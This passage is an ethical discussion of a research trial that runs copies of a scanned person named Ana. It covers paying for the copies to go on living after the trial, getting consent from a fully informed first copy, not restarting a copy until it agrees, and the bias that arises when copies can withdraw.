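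Some of the free copies will want to go on living after the trial ends. At $10 an hour, running twenty of them around the clock costs about $1.75 million a year. The researcher has to secure that money before she begins, or she will have given twenty copies a good life for three months and then ended it to save on hardware. She also has to provide for the copies she starts for the later interviews. Each wakes up remembering three months at the firm, and may have just been asked whether it would like to leave.

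Ana can agree to the scan and to her own questionnaires, but she won't be the one doing the auditing. A better procedure is to start a single copy, tell it everything about the trial, and give it a week to talk to whomever it likes. If it agrees, the researcher saves its state and starts both groups from that state. Every copy in the trial will then remember agreeing after it knew what being a copy was like and that it might end up at the firm.

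The researcher could abuse this procedure by restarting the copy until it says yes. To guard against that, she could ask ten copies separately and go ahead only if nearly all of them agree. If three refuse and she uses the state of one that agreed, she is picking the answer she wanted.

Even a copy that agreed freely may regret it once it is at the firm, so it needs a right to withdraw. If only the contented copies stay, their answers will make the firm look better than it is, so the researcher should also question the copies that leave and include their answers. But the firm's ordinary copies can't leave, and a copy that can may bear the work better because of it. A trial that copies could properly consent to would therefore probably understate the effect of three months on a copy that can't leave.
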